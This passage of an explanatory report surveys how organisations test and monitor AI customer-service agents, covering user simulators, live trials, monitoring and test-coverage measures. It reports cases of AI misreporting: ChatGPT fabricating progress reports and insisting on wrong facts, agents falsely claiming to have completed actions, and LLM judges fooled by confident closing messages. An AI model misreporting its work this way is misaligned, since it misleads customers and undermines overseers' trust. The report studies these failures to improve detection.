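A replay can't show how a customer would have answered a question the old card agent never asked, but a language model playing the customer can supply an answer. After that, the bank can try the new version on a few real customers, then keep checking live conversations once everyone has it.

### Simulation at the tool boundary

The bank's test cases already use a simulated customer, with a test database behind the agent's tools. Somebody has to build that database and fill it for every case. A tool simulator needs no database. It intercepts the agent's tool calls and makes up replies in the real tool's format.

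Suppose a simulated customer has lost a debit card and recently moved house. The agent looks up the account, and the simulator returns two active cards and the old address. The agent then changes the address and looks up the account again, and the simulator must now return the new address. If the simulator's replies contradict each other, the agent may fail even though it acted correctly.

*Screen Before You Serve*, a Nubank study published in September 2026 and revised in November, used a simulator called Snowglobe. Snowglobe reads a description of the agent and its tools and works out how the tools depend on one another. It then gives each simulated customer a goal, a writing style and account data. Each conversation ends when the customer reaches the goal or can't reach it, or when the conversation hits a length limit.

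This tests which tools the agent chooses, in what order, and what it does when a customer changes their mind. At Nubank it exposed failed tool calls and a server that lacked the component for reading them. It doesn't test the systems behind the tools. The real database might reject an order that the simulator accepted, or take 20 seconds to save it. Nothing lasts beyond the conversation, so a customer who returns the next day won't find their order. Side effects such as text messages are missing too. Tools that only read data, such as a search of help articles, can stay connected to the real service.

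### Nubank's four checks

Nubank's Card Delivery agent did much the same job as the hypothetical bank's card agent. Nubank had already deployed four versions of it, so the team could compare simulated conversations with real ones. For each version, the team took 1,000 real conversations that had not been used to set up the simulator, and generated 250 simulated ones.

In the first check, which compared length, the median simulated customer wrote 111 words in six messages, while the median real customer wrote 19 words in three. Almost a quarter of the real conversations contained only one customer message.

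For the second check, the team converted each conversation into an embedding and compared the average embeddings. Simulated conversations were closer to real ones than to conversations about other subjects. This is an easy test to pass, and a much simpler simulator, a general model with a written prompt, also passed it.

The third check matters most for release decisions. An LLM judge graded real and simulated conversations on five criteria, such as whether the agent checked the delivery details, and the team averaged the failure rates:

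| Version of the agent | Real conversations | Snowglobe | Simpler simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 33.1% | 45.3% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 55.6% | 43.2% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 33.8% | 37.9% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 30.3% | 45.7% |

Snowglobe ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. The simpler simulator ranked the best version last. Snowglobe's correlation with the real scores was 0.74, but with only four versions, the 95% range runs from about −0.77 to 0.99, and a random order would do at least as well one time in six. The sizes of the simulated changes were also unreliable. Between versions 1 and 2, the real failure rate rose by about 3 points and the simulated one by more than 22.

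Finally, seven experts read 50 real and 50 simulated conversations, without the tool calls, and tried to tell which were which. They correctly identified 42 of the real conversations and 35 of the simulated ones, or 77% overall, compared with 50% for guessing, so the simulation was convincing only some of the time.

Two of the study's 16 authors work for Guardrails AI, which makes Snowglobe, and the others work for Nubank. They describe the simulation as a way to screen candidates before a live trial and don't expect it to reproduce live scores, which fits the evidence.

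### What happened with real customers

Nubank replaced its Card Delivery agent with Card Management, which handles a wider range of requests. The team tested five versions of the new agent in simulation and measured how often each passed a customer to a human unnecessarily. The rate was 22.4% for the first version, between 28.8% and 34.0% for the next three, and 16.0% for the fifth. Nubank then compared the new agent with the old one in a live trial. In a later trial, it replaced the new agent's language model, GPT-5.2, with Qwen3.5, whose weights anyone can download.

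| Live trial | Change in self-service rate (95% range) | Change in satisfaction score (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Card Management against Card Delivery | +4.90 points (4.08 to 5.71) | +36.69 points (32.81 to 40.57) |
| Qwen3.5 against GPT-5.2 | +8.82 points (7.95 to 9.69) | −1.21 points (−3.97 to 1.55) |

The self-service rate is the share of sessions in which customers finished their business without asking for a human. The satisfaction score, taken from a survey after the conversation, is the percentage of customers who would warmly recommend the service minus the percentage who are critical, so it can range from −100 to 100. Changing the model had no statistically significant effect on satisfaction, and the slowest replies became about 25% faster.

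The trials are good evidence that both changes helped, but weaker evidence about the simulator. Card Management differed from Card Delivery in many ways besides the prompt the team improved through simulation. Customers also never used the versions the team dropped, so nobody knows whether one of those would have done just as well.

The search for a new model is a better example of why simulation is useful. The team tried 29 configurations in over 16,000 simulated conversations, and one of them left 61% of conversations incomplete. Testing all 29 on customers would have been slow and would have given some of them poor service. The simulation also showed that Qwen3.5 failed 35.2% of the checks on retrieving information, compared with 2.4% for GPT-5.2, and changes to the prompt then reduced these failures.

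Nubank also reports that it produced a new version every 4.4 days with simulation, compared with every 21.2 days for the earlier agent. Simulation probably helped, since 100 simulated conversations took under ten minutes, but the team could also build on what it had learned from the earlier agent.

### How artificial customers differ from real ones

Simulated customers can be too cooperative as well as too talkative. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulators gave all their details at once, rarely seemed unsure and quietly changed course when the agent made a mistake, whereas people pushed back. Agents succeeded more often with the simulators than with people. On a 100-point index of similarity to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0,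 while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers.

The choice of simulator also changes the score. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), the same shopping agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. The bank should therefore keep the simulator fixed when it compares two versions of the card agent, as Nubank did.

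Seshadri and colleagues also gave 18 of the tasks to people. They had chosen tasks on which the agent succeeded 50% of the time on average with simulated customers. With participants in the United States, it succeeded 45.2% of the time. The gap was larger for some groups of tasks. On tasks where the agent succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people, and on tasks where it always failed in simulation, it succeeded 30.8% of the time. Part of these larger gaps comes from sorting tasks by a few simulated runs, because some tasks land in the bottom group through bad luck. The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%), a difference that would not show up in a test with only one kind of simulated customer.

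The people in both studies were acting out problems such as a lost parcel or a missed flight. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) instead used 2,790 real sales conversations from a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in each conversation, a simulator wrote the customer's next message, and a language model classified both that message and the real one. Among customers who never bought, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. The simulated customers asked about prices when the real ones said they were busy.

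Chen argues that simulators fail specifically on people who will walk away. But even a perfect simulator would show some of this pattern, because a real customer's message reflects a decision hidden from the simulator. The simulated customers' excess of interest overall is stronger evidence of a flaw. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest cut this excess to a fifth of its original size but barely changed the difference between buyers and non-buyers, as one would expect if much of that difference came from hidden information.

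A company with enough chat logs can train its own models to simulate customers. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (Veyret, Brabant and colleagues, 2026), the telecoms company Orange trained small models on about 88,000 technical-support chats. Sixteen volunteers could hardly tell the best model's conversations from real ones, although they easily spotted those by GPT-4o mini, an older general-purpose model guided by a prompt. A trained classifier, however, correctly identified 97.7% of conversations as real or simulated. Seeming real to a person is therefore a weaker test of a simulator than resembling real customers as a group.

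*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) checks separately whether agents rank in the same order with simulated users as with real ones, whether the simulated users behave like real users as a group, and whether each one stays faithful to the person it imitates. When the bank is choosing between two versions of the card agent, the ranking matters most. The bank can begin by simulating versions it has already released and comparing their ranking with its live results.

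### Shadow tests, canary releases and A/B tests

A live trial uses real requests and real systems, and the bank can choose how much harm a bad version could do.

| Method | Who receives the new version's replies | What the bank can learn | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow test | Nobody | How the two versions differ on the same live requests | Days, depending on traffic |
| Canary release | A small share of customers | Whether the new version crashes, slows down or often annoys people | Usually a day or two |
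| A/B test | A random group, often half of customers | Whether customers fare better with the new version | Days to months |

In a shadow test, the new version runs in parallel with the current one, but users see only the current one's replies. *RAGOps* (2025) describes this method for systems that search documents. It suits the contract assistant because both versions answer the same live questions from the same up-to-date archive, and a lawyer can compare the answers later. It suits the card agent less well because the shadow version must not order real cards, and once its reply differs from the current version's, the customer is responding to something it didn't say.

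Shadow tests can reveal faults that depend on timing. In experiments reported in *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a shadow stage found on average eight cases of unstable retries and 17 departures from policy that isolated tests had missed. The experiments used software for embodied agents, such as robots, so the numbers don't apply directly to a bank. But a bank's agent that retries too soon when a real service is slow could easily order two cards instead of one.

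A canary release gives the new version to a small group of users first. Commey recommends sending it 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours and returning immediately to the old version if quality or satisfaction drops. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) advises running high-risk features in shadow first and deciding in advance what would stop a limited rollout. The bank might stop the rollout after a single card order without an identity check.

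Canary releases are good at catching frequent failures. If the card agent has 20,000 conversations a month, 10% of the traffic over two days is about 130 conversations. A failure that occurs in one conversation in 100 has a 73% chance of appearing at least once, but one that occurs in one in 1,000 has a 12% chance. Some harm, such as a replacement card that never arrives, also takes longer than two days to show up.

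An A/B test assigns customers to versions at random, so if results differ by more than chance would explain, the version caused the difference. Suppose 60% of the bank's customers finish without a human and each version gets half the traffic. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change, the bank needs about 1,500 conversations in each group, which takes less than a week. For a one-point change, it needs about 38,000 in each group, which takes almost four months.

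A/B tests are poorly suited to detecting rare harm. To detect an increase in cards sent to thieves from one to two per 1,000 conversations, the bank would need about 24,000 conversations in each group, and dozens of thieves would get cards during the test. A/B tests also reveal little about harm they don't measure, as OpenAI found when users liked its over-agreeable update.

### What monitoring finds and misses

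After the release, the bank can watch every conversation but usually doesn't know the right answers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, lists this among the main obstacles. Correct labels for live data are often late, expensive or nonexistent. Human reviewers may not keep up with the volume, and people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. One participant complained that it was unclear what anyone would do when monitoring detected an anomaly.

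The bank therefore needs several sources of evidence with different blind spots:

| Source | Likely to find | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Programmed checks | A promised card with no order in the database | Breaches of rules that nobody has written down |
| LLM judge | Replies that are rude, unclear or in the wrong language | A confident but false claim |
| Human review of a random sample | Common problems nobody expected | Rare problems |
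| Complaints | Serious harm that the customer notices | Errors the customer doesn't know about |
| Corrections by staff | Orders that an employee had to reverse | Anything nobody checked |

A failure rate estimated from reviewed conversations has to account for how they were sampled. Suppose automated checks flag 1,000 of a month's 20,000 conversations, and people review 200 flagged and 200 unflagged ones. They find real failures in 60 of the flagged conversations and 2 of the unflagged ones. The pooled rate, 62 out of 400 or 15.5%, is far too high because half the sample was flagged, compared with only 5% of all conversations. The correct calculation applies 30% to the 1,000 flagged conversations and 1% to the other 19,000, which gives 490 failures, or about 2.5%. This estimate is still rough because reviewers found only two failures among the unflagged conversations, which could contain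 anywhere from about 20 to almost 700 in total.

Failures that look like successes are especially dangerous because a customer who is told that a refund is on its way has no reason to complain until it fails to arrive. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 attempts at simulated customer-service tasks by agents built on eight model families. In 45% of the failed airline tasks and 47% of the failed retail tasks, the agent claimed to have taken an action, but the records contradicted the claim.

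LLM judges were poor at spotting these cases because they took confident closing messages as evidence of success. The best judge scored 0.65 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen, but it needs labelled examples from the same kind of work. For the card agent, the bank can do better than either by comparing each claim with the database.

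In telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could also check and change things, false claims made up only 3% of failures. Advani suggests that independent checking may explain this, though results from telecoms alone can't prove it. The bank could ask customers to confirm in the app that the old card is blocked.

No database check will find a wrong notice period, and the employee is unlikely to report it. The bank can have lawyers grade a random sample of answers, and it can also trace every missed deadline back to the conversation before it. For the card agent, it can link conversations to later events, such as a second call within a week or a disputed payment on the new card.

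People should also use the product. Wu set aside half an hour a week to look at the personal assistant as a user would, with no coding allowed. These sessions kept finding more faults than the automated checks did. A daily review by a language model also found real faults, but the reviewer had bugs of its own and once reported a complete text as cut off.

### Worsening mood as a clue

Monitoring for known failures can't find kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. To find these, Sheahan searched for ChatGPT users who were becoming unhappy. When a language model detected that a conversation's mood had worsened, it searched for anything ChatGPT had done that might have caused the change. The models then grouped similar problems. The search covered only users who allowed this use of their data.

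In one conversation, ChatGPT kept promising to work in the background and deliver a result later, which it could not do. The user waited for hours, increasingly frustrated, while ChatGPT made up progress reports. In another, it gave a user details of the wrong earthquake and insisted they were correct when the user objected.

Violations of OpenAI's rules for its models were about twice as likely in conversations where the mood worsened. That helps reviewers decide where to look, but most violations may still be elsewhere. If the mood worsens in 10% of conversations and violations are twice as common there as in the rest, those conversations contain only about 18% of all violations. For the card agent, a worsening mood could even be misleading, because many customers are upset about a theft whatever the agent does, while a thief who gets a card is happy with the result.

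### From incident to test case

Suppose a customer reports a lost card, and the card agent orders a replacement. Two messages later the customer finds the old card and asks the agent to cancel. The agent replies that it has cancelled the order, but it hasn't. A week later the new card arrives, and the customer complains. The bank can turn this incident into a test case in five steps:

1. Save the transcript, the tool calls and the exact version of the agent, and confirm from the order records what went wrong.
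2. Rebuild the account as it was before the conversation, with invented personal details, and remove whatever the failure doesn't depend on.
3. Write the pass criterion. Here, the agent must either cancel the order or admit that it can't.
4. Run the faulty version several times to check that the case detects the problem. If the agent fails one time in five, five runs have a 33% chance of showing nothing.
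5. Fix the agent, run the case again and add it to the regression suite, along with some variations.

The variations should include customers for whom the opposite behaviour is right, such as one who finds the old card but still wants the new one. Anthropic learned this while testing when Claude should search the web. Tests that only reward searching can produce a model that searches for almost everything, so the team also wrote questions Claude should answer from memory.

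Anthropic considers 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures a great start for a new suite. Such tasks are good for catching regressions, but a suite made only of past failures gives a distorted estimate of overall quality. Suppose the current card agent always fails on a certain 3% of requests. A new version also fails on 3%, and it is equally likely to fail on requests the current agent handles and on those it doesn't. If the bank builds a suite from 100 of the current agent's failures, the current agent will score 0% and the new version about 97%, although they are equally good.

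The suite can also overstate the agent's quality. Once the team has fixed all 100 failures, the current agent scores 100%, even if it still fails in 2% of live conversations in ways that nobody has reported. The suite contains only failures that someone noticed, so a mistake like the wrong notice period may never get in. To estimate overall quality, the bank needs a separate random sample of live conversations, including those that went well, and should report the two scores separately.

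## How much of a use case's behaviour do its tests cover?

A suite that combines designed cases, past incidents and sampled conversations still tests only part of what the card agent might do. To state that part as a percentage, the bank would need to count everything it could have tested. Nobody can do this for an agent that accepts any message a customer types, so every coverage measure counts something narrower.

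### What code coverage can still measure

In ordinary software, the code provides a total against which to measure test coverage. Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that run during testing, and branch coverage is the share of possible routes at each decision that the tests take. If a program charges extra postage for foreign addresses and no test uses one, the coverage report shows that the line adding the charge never ran.

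A code coverage report doesn't show how thoroughly the card agent's most important decisions have been tested. The same code passes a message to the language model and carries out the resulting tool call whether the message comes from a cardholder or a thief, and one successful conversation might run nearly every line of it. But whether the agent sends the card depends on how the model responds to the message, and there is no limit to the messages customers might send.

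The scaffold around the model is ordinary code and has bugs like any other. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) studied the developers' own tests for ten popular open-source agents. On average, the tests ran 44% of the lines that depend on the model's output, such as those that read a tool call and run the tool (range 5% to 93%). The team then built a program that writes tests for this code, and it found 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown. The bank should therefore measure code coverage for the scaffold, but it needs other measures for the agent's behaviour.

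| Measure | Example for the card agent | What a high figure can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements tested | 36 of 40 written rules | Needs that nobody wrote down |
| Combinations tested | 160 of 160 pairs of conditions | Failures that need three conditions, or one not on the list |
| Traffic that resembles a test | 92% of conversations | Rare requests where a mistake is costly |
| Tools, paths and states exercised | 5 of 5 tools | The right tool used for the wrong person |
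| Known kinds of failure found | 18 of 20 kinds | Kinds that nobody has discovered |

### Requirements with a test

To measure requirements coverage, the bank numbers the rules in the card agent's specification and notes which ones each test checks. This method would have exposed OpenAI's untested rule against sycophancy, but not the confirmation text sent to a stolen phone, because the bank had no rule about that. One test per rule is also a low standard, because a test with an honest customer who answers every question is enough to mark the identity rule as covered.

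In July 2026, Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, proposed a way to link tests to requirements automatically. Their method is for programs that a language model writes from a description. It splits the description into separate requirements and asks a model whether a given test is consistent with them. It then makes the model pay more attention to one requirement and asks again. If the model becomes more confident, the test counts as covering that requirement. The condition is

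H(test, with one requirement emphasised) − H(test) < τ

where H measures the model's surprise at the test and τ is a threshold of zero or slightly below. Prompt coverage is the share of requirements that at least one test covers.

One example in the paper is a function that averages the whole numbers from n to m and must return −1 if n is greater than m. A faulty version leaves out the −1 rule. Two ordinary tests still run every line of it, because the missing rule has no lines to run. Prompt coverage would show that no test checks the rule.

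Tambon and colleagues collected 156 faulty programs whose faults an initial set of tests had missed, and had GPT-4.1 nano write more tests. The new tests caught 82 of the faults when the model was shown which requirements lacked a test, and 32 when it was shown which lines of code had not run.

The coverage measure may not be the main reason for this large difference. In the second group, the model was reading faulty code and may have copied the faults into its expected answers. On its tests, 89 of the faulty programs behaved differently from correct ones, but most of those tests expected the wrong result. The experiment had no third group in which the model saw the requirements without coverage marks. It is good evidence that tests should come from the requirements instead of the code, and weaker evidence for the calculation itself. It also used short Python exercises, not agents. A person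 at the bank could do the linking for 40 rules in an afternoon.

### Combinations of conditions

The card agent may cope with a new address and with a slow identity service but fail when it meets both. Suppose the bank lists five conditions, each with four values:

- **Reason for the request:** lost, stolen, damaged or never arrived
- **Delivery address:** on file, new, a hotel or abroad
- **Identity check:** passes, fails, times out or is incomplete
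- **Account:** one card, two cards, a card already blocked or a replacement already ordered
- **Customer:** clear, vague, impatient or likely to change their mind

Five conditions with four possible values each make 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations. Running each one five times would take 5,120 conversations. Pairwise testing needs fewer tests because it requires only that every pair of values from different conditions appears together in at least one test. There are ten ways to choose two of the five conditions and 16 pairs of values for each choice, which gives 160 pairs. Each test contains ten pairs, so 16 tests are enough if no pair appears twice, and such a set of tests exists.

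A smaller example with three conditions and two values each shows how this works:

| Test | Card | Address | Identity service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lost | On file | Works |
| 2 | Lost | New | Times out |
| 3 | Stolen | On file | Times out |
| 4 | Stolen | New | Works |

These four tests include all 12 pairs but only four of the eight full combinations. One of the missing four is a stolen card, a new address and an identity service that times out, which is probably the combination most useful to a thief. In the larger example, the 16 tests include only 160 of the 640 possible triples. Covering every triple would take 64 tests. The bank could run the 16 and add the most dangerous triples by hand.

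The number of combinations to cover depends on which conditions someone thought to list. The five conditions here don't include the location of the customer's phone, so a suite could cover all 1,024 combinations and still miss the text sent to the stolen phone.

### Common requests and costly ones

The bank can also compare its tests with what customers ask. Suppose staff sort the card agent's conversations into 50 intents, where an intent is what the customer wants, such as replacing a damaged card. The suite has cases for 30 of them, or 60%, but because these are the common ones, they account for 92% of conversations.

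The other 8% may include the requests where a mistake costs most. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, suggest multiplying the probability of each under-tested category by a weight for the harm a failure would do. If the bank does this for every intent, tested or not, it can calculate what share of the weighted total its tests cover. Suppose five of the untested intents, such as a request from someone who says they are the customer's carer, could put a card in the wrong hands, and the bank gives them 100 times the usual weight:

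| Intents | Share of conversations | Harm weight | Share × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tested | 92% | 1 | 0.92 |
| 15 untested, minor | 7% | 1 | 0.07 |
| 5 untested, serious | 1% | 100 | 1.00 |

The tests cover 0.92 of a total of 1.99, so coverage weighted by harm is 46%. It would be 77% if the serious intents had a weight of 20 instead of 100. Because the result depends so heavily on this judgement, the bank should settle the weights before it calculates the figure, and list the five serious intents next to it. Writing test cases for those five would raise weighted coverage to 96% and unweighted coverage by one percentage point.

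Some teams may prefer to skip the sorting and count a conversation as covered if its embedding is close enough to a test case's. This is quicker but can mislead. "Please send a new card to my home" and "Please send a new card to my new home" are almost identical, but the second request is much riskier. A team could also raise its coverage without writing a test, by relaxing the definition of "close enough".

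### Requests nobody has seen yet

A list of intents drawn from past conversations leaves out whatever customers have not yet asked. The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical method from the 1950s, indicates how much that might be. Suppose reviewers label a random sample of 1,000 conversations in finer detail than before, and 40 intents appear exactly once. The estimated share of traffic with intents absent from the sample is

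40 / 1,000 = 4%

This is because, if one conversation is picked at random from the sample, there is a 4% chance that its intent appears in none of the other 999. The bank's next conversation is in almost the same position, so the chance that its intent is new is also about 4%. At 20,000 conversations a month, that would be about 800 with an intent the sample doesn't contain.

Ecologists use similar reasoning to estimate how many species they have yet to find. *STADS* (2018) applies it to software testing to estimate the chance that the next randomly generated input will be of a new kind. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a related method to estimate how much of a language model's knowledge has not yet appeared in its outputs.

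The estimate depends on how finely the reviewers divide the intents. If they treat "moved house" and "staying at a hotel" as one intent, fewer intents will appear only once and the estimate will fall. Pal and colleagues demonstrate this with motion-sensor recordings. Sorting about 1,500 recordings by activity gave 14 categories. Adding sensor tilt and movement intensity raised the number to 78, and a larger share of the recordings fell into poorly represented categories.

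Pal and colleagues' main result is that about 95% of cases, in both sensor and hospital data, fall into categories with fewer than five examples. The figure is high in large part because the categories are fine and the samples are small. The hospital data contained only 275 admissions. They also calculated the figure from each category's share of the sample, which gives unseen categories a probability of zero, so it is not really a Good–Turing estimate.

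The 4% is useful to the bank mainly as a warning that its list is incomplete. It holds only while customers behave as they did in the sample, and it doesn't show whether the missing intents are harmless. Reviewers can read another 1,000 conversations to see which new intents appear, then write test cases for the serious ones.

### Tools, paths and states

Other measures count what the agent does during a test. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a technical report from March, defines five of them. The card agent might score as follows:

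| Measure | What it counts | Card agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Tools used in tests, out of all its tools | 5 of 5, or 100% |
| Decision paths | Different sequences of steps seen, out of an estimated total | 60 of 80, or 75% |
| States | Different situations seen, n, scored as 1 − e^(−n/λ) | n = 50 and λ = 50, or 63% |
| Boundaries | Extreme input values tried, such as an empty address | 12 of 20, or 60% |
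| Models | Language models tested, out of those the bank may use | 1 of 2, or 50% |

Two of these denominators are estimates. In the formula for states, λ is the number of states the team expects, and the team can learn the actual number only by testing. For paths, the estimated total is d + f₁² / (2f₂), where d is the number of different paths seen, f₁ the number seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. If a suite has found 60 paths, 20 of them once and 10 twice, the estimated total is 60 + 400/20 = 80. If one more test reveals a new path, the estimated total rises to 83 and coverage falls from 75% to 73%, although the suite has improved.

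Bhardwaj combines the five scores with a geometric mean, the fifth root of their product, so a very low score on one measure lowers the total sharply. The card agent's total is 68%. The five separate scores are more useful than the total, which can rise without any new tests. For example, if the bank dropped its plan to support a second language model, the score for models would become 100% and the total would rise to 78%.

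The report also argues that suites with higher coverage find more faults, and cites its experiments as confirmation. It gives tokens, cost and response time for those 5,250 runs with five language models, but not how coverage relates to the faults found. Bhardwaj writes that experiments with deliberately introduced regressions are still in preparation, so for now the link is an assumption.

A perfect score does not rule out the bank's worst failure, because a thief who knows the customer's date of birth can get a card in a conversation that uses all five tools.

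### Coverage inside the model

Researchers have also tried to measure coverage from a model's internal activity. For small neural networks, a common measure is neuron coverage, the share of units that respond strongly to at least one test. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) argues that neuron coverage works badly for safety tests of large language models because most of the activity has nothing to do with safety.

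They first feed the model about 100 harmful requests, called the calibration set, and record its internal activity. They then use a standard statistical technique to find the 64 main directions in which that activity varies, and treat these directions as safety concepts. Finally, they measure how far a test suite activates the directions. Three of their six criteria measure individual directions, and the other three measure combinations.

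Adding harmless requests to a safety suite should not improve its coverage. When they were added to two sets of harmful prompts, the average of five neuron-based measures rose by 22% and 43%, but RACC's average rose by only 0.8% and 2.7%. RACC also rose by about half when a suite of the same size covered ten kinds of harm instead of two.

However, RACC depends on its calibration set. Wei and colleagues compared test suites with the same size and number of categories, and the score was 25% lower for kinds of harm that were not in the calibration set than for kinds that were. A low score can therefore mean that the calibration set is too narrow, and a high score is little evidence that a suite covers harms missing from that set. The experiments used older open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The method also needs access to the model's internal activity, which a bank that rents its model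 doesn't have. It would probably help little with impersonation, because a thief who politely answers the identity questions writes nothing that looks harmful.

### Known kinds of failure

The bank could also list every kind of failure it knows about from incidents, complaints and reviews, and count how many its suite can reproduce. The DeepTest 2026 competition used a version of this measure to compare four programs that generate tests. The programs wrote questions for assistants that answer drivers' questions from a car manual, and a test succeeded if the assistant left out a relevant safety warning (Sorokin, Vasilev and Pasini, 2026, *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026*).

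To calculate failure coverage, the organisers pooled all the questions that had exposed a failure and grouped similar ones into clusters. A program's coverage was the share of clusters in which it had found at least one failure. Failures that no program found were not in the pool, so missing them did not lower any program's score. The scores also depended on an LLM judge, which decided what counted as a failure and made some mistakes (its F1 score was 0.82, where 1 is perfect).

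The winning program, ATLAS, had the highest failure coverage of the four, at 83%. But a simple baseline, in which a language model wrote questions about randomly chosen warnings, averaged about 85% across the same systems and manuals. ATLAS did better at getting an assistant to omit the manual's warnings, succeeding with 54% of them compared with the baseline's 41%. This second measure is easier to trust because the list of warnings existed before the competition and did not depend on what the programs found.

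The bank's specification can serve the same purpose as the manual. For failures that appear in no document, two teams could search separately and compare their lists. Suppose one team finds 20 kinds of failure, the other finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The estimated total is then 20 × 15 / 12, or 25, of which the teams have found 23. The estimate will be too low if both teams overlook the same failures, as colleagues often do.

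### Deliberate faults

A test can trigger a fault without detecting it. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) examined high-coverage test suites for code written by language models. The tests often ran the faulty part of a program but did not check for the correct behaviour, so they passed. The card agent's suite could miss faults in the same way. A test customer who has just moved house covers the "new address" intent, but if the scorer checks only that one card is on its way, the test passes even if the card goes to the old address.

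To find such gaps, the bank can put deliberate faults into a copy of the agent and see whether the suite fails. Software testers call this mutation testing, and the share of seeded faults that a suite detects is its mutation score. The bank might try these:

| Seeded fault | Check that should fail |
|---|---|
| Remove the instruction to verify identity | The identity check comes before the order |
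| Make the order tool report success without saving the order | Exactly one replacement is in the database |
| Make the agent block the wrong card | The missing card is blocked |
| Send the confirmation to a stolen phone | None, so the suite still passes |

Someone should read the transcripts whenever the suite still passes. The suite may have a gap, as it does in the last row, or the agent may have kept verifying identity without the instruction, leaving no failure to detect. GPT-4.1 similarly looked up customers' details at Nubank without being told to. To tell the two apart, the bank should run both copies several times and compare their pass rates as well as their transcripts.

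Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, applied this method to ten systems in which several agents hand work to each other. They seeded 1,084 faults and carried out 29,601 runs. In an airline example, one fault lets the agent that answers general questions change a passenger's seat. The researchers built three suites to imitate common ways of testing:

| Suite | Faults that changed how agents worked together | Faults that allowed a forbidden tool call |
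|---|---|---|
| A developer's quick checks | 72% detected | 56% detected |
| One or two tests per agent | 56% detected | 50% detected |
| A random tenth of all possible tests | 49% detected | 40% detected |

A fourth suite, with a test for every connection and restriction, detected every fault. This result was guaranteed because the study counted only faults that at least one of those tests had exposed.

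The other suites did worst on faults that removed a restriction, detecting 19% to 28% of them, but in this experiment the tool stayed blocked even without the restriction. It is more worrying that the three suites detected only 27% to 38% of the cases where deleting an agent's instructions changed its behaviour.

Companies' own suites may do better or worse than these imitations, which ran on an older model, GPT-4.1 mini. The study also counted detections generously, usually treating a fault as detected if the agents behaved differently from before. A real suite detects a fault only if a scorer treats the difference as a failure.

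A test suite of only legitimate customer requests will rarely show whether the card agent refuses what it should. The bank also needs at least one test for each forbidden action in which someone tries to get the agent to take it.

### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Software engineers have long argued about whether test coverage indicates how well a suite finds faults. Larger suites usually have higher coverage and also find more faults, so the two rise together even if coverage itself adds nothing. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites a study by Inozemtseva and Holmes that found no strong correlation between coverage and fault detection among suites of the same size. It also cites evidence that suites which detect more seeded faults tend to detect more real ones.

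Recent evidence on language models is mixed. In the study of code written by models, high line and branch coverage and even a high mutation score did not guarantee that a test suite would find the faults. In Xiong and colleagues' study, the agents' tests ran on average 44% of the code that depends on a model's output but detected only 34% of the faults seeded there. The figures were 28% and 25% for Browser Use, and 45% and 24% for SWE-agent.

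Tambon and colleagues did find a benefit from prompt coverage after allowing for the number of tests. With only three tests per program, going from no coverage to full coverage raised the chance of detecting a fault by 15 to 39 percentage points on one set of exercises, depending on which model measured coverage. On a harder set, the gain was 7 to 9 points. The gain shrank as the number of tests grew, and on the harder set it disappeared.

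None of these studies checked whether higher coverage before release led to fewer failures in live use. The bank should therefore be wary of setting a coverage target for its release gate. A team that has to reach 95% can raise the figure by adding one easy case for each missing item, even if those cases could never fail. Bhardwaj's proposed gate sends a version with low coverage to a person for review instead of blocking it. That works best if the reviewer gets a list of the untested rules, intents and forbidden actions along with the percentage, and can ask for a test of any where a failure could cause serious harm.

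## How does an organisation judge whether its AI systems are sufficiently validated?

A reviewer who knows the card agent can ask for tests of its untested rules. But the bank's directors have to judge whether every AI system in the bank is sufficiently validated. They have never used most of these systems, and they may have only one percentage to base that judgement on.

### Counting the whole inventory

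Suppose the bank's inventory, its list of AI systems in use, has 40 entries. The share it can call validated runs from 90% to 30%, depending on the question:

| Question | Systems | Share of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system run in the shared harness? | 36 | 90% |
| Does it also have tests written for its use case? | 25 | 62.5% |
| Did those tests run on the version now in use? | 18 | 45% |
| Has anyone compared the results with production? | 12 | 30% |

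Each row counts only systems that also meet the conditions in the rows above it. Eleven systems run in the harness with only generic tests, such as a public benchmark of the underlying language model. Another seven have their own tests but have been changed since those tests were last run. A manager who tells the directors that the harness covers 90% of the bank's AI is correct, but the directors will probably take the figure to mean much more than it does.

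The third figure can fall sharply in a day. If ten of the 18 systems use the same supplier's model and the supplier replaces it, only eight systems, or 20% of the inventory, still have current results until the harness has rerun the suites for the other ten.

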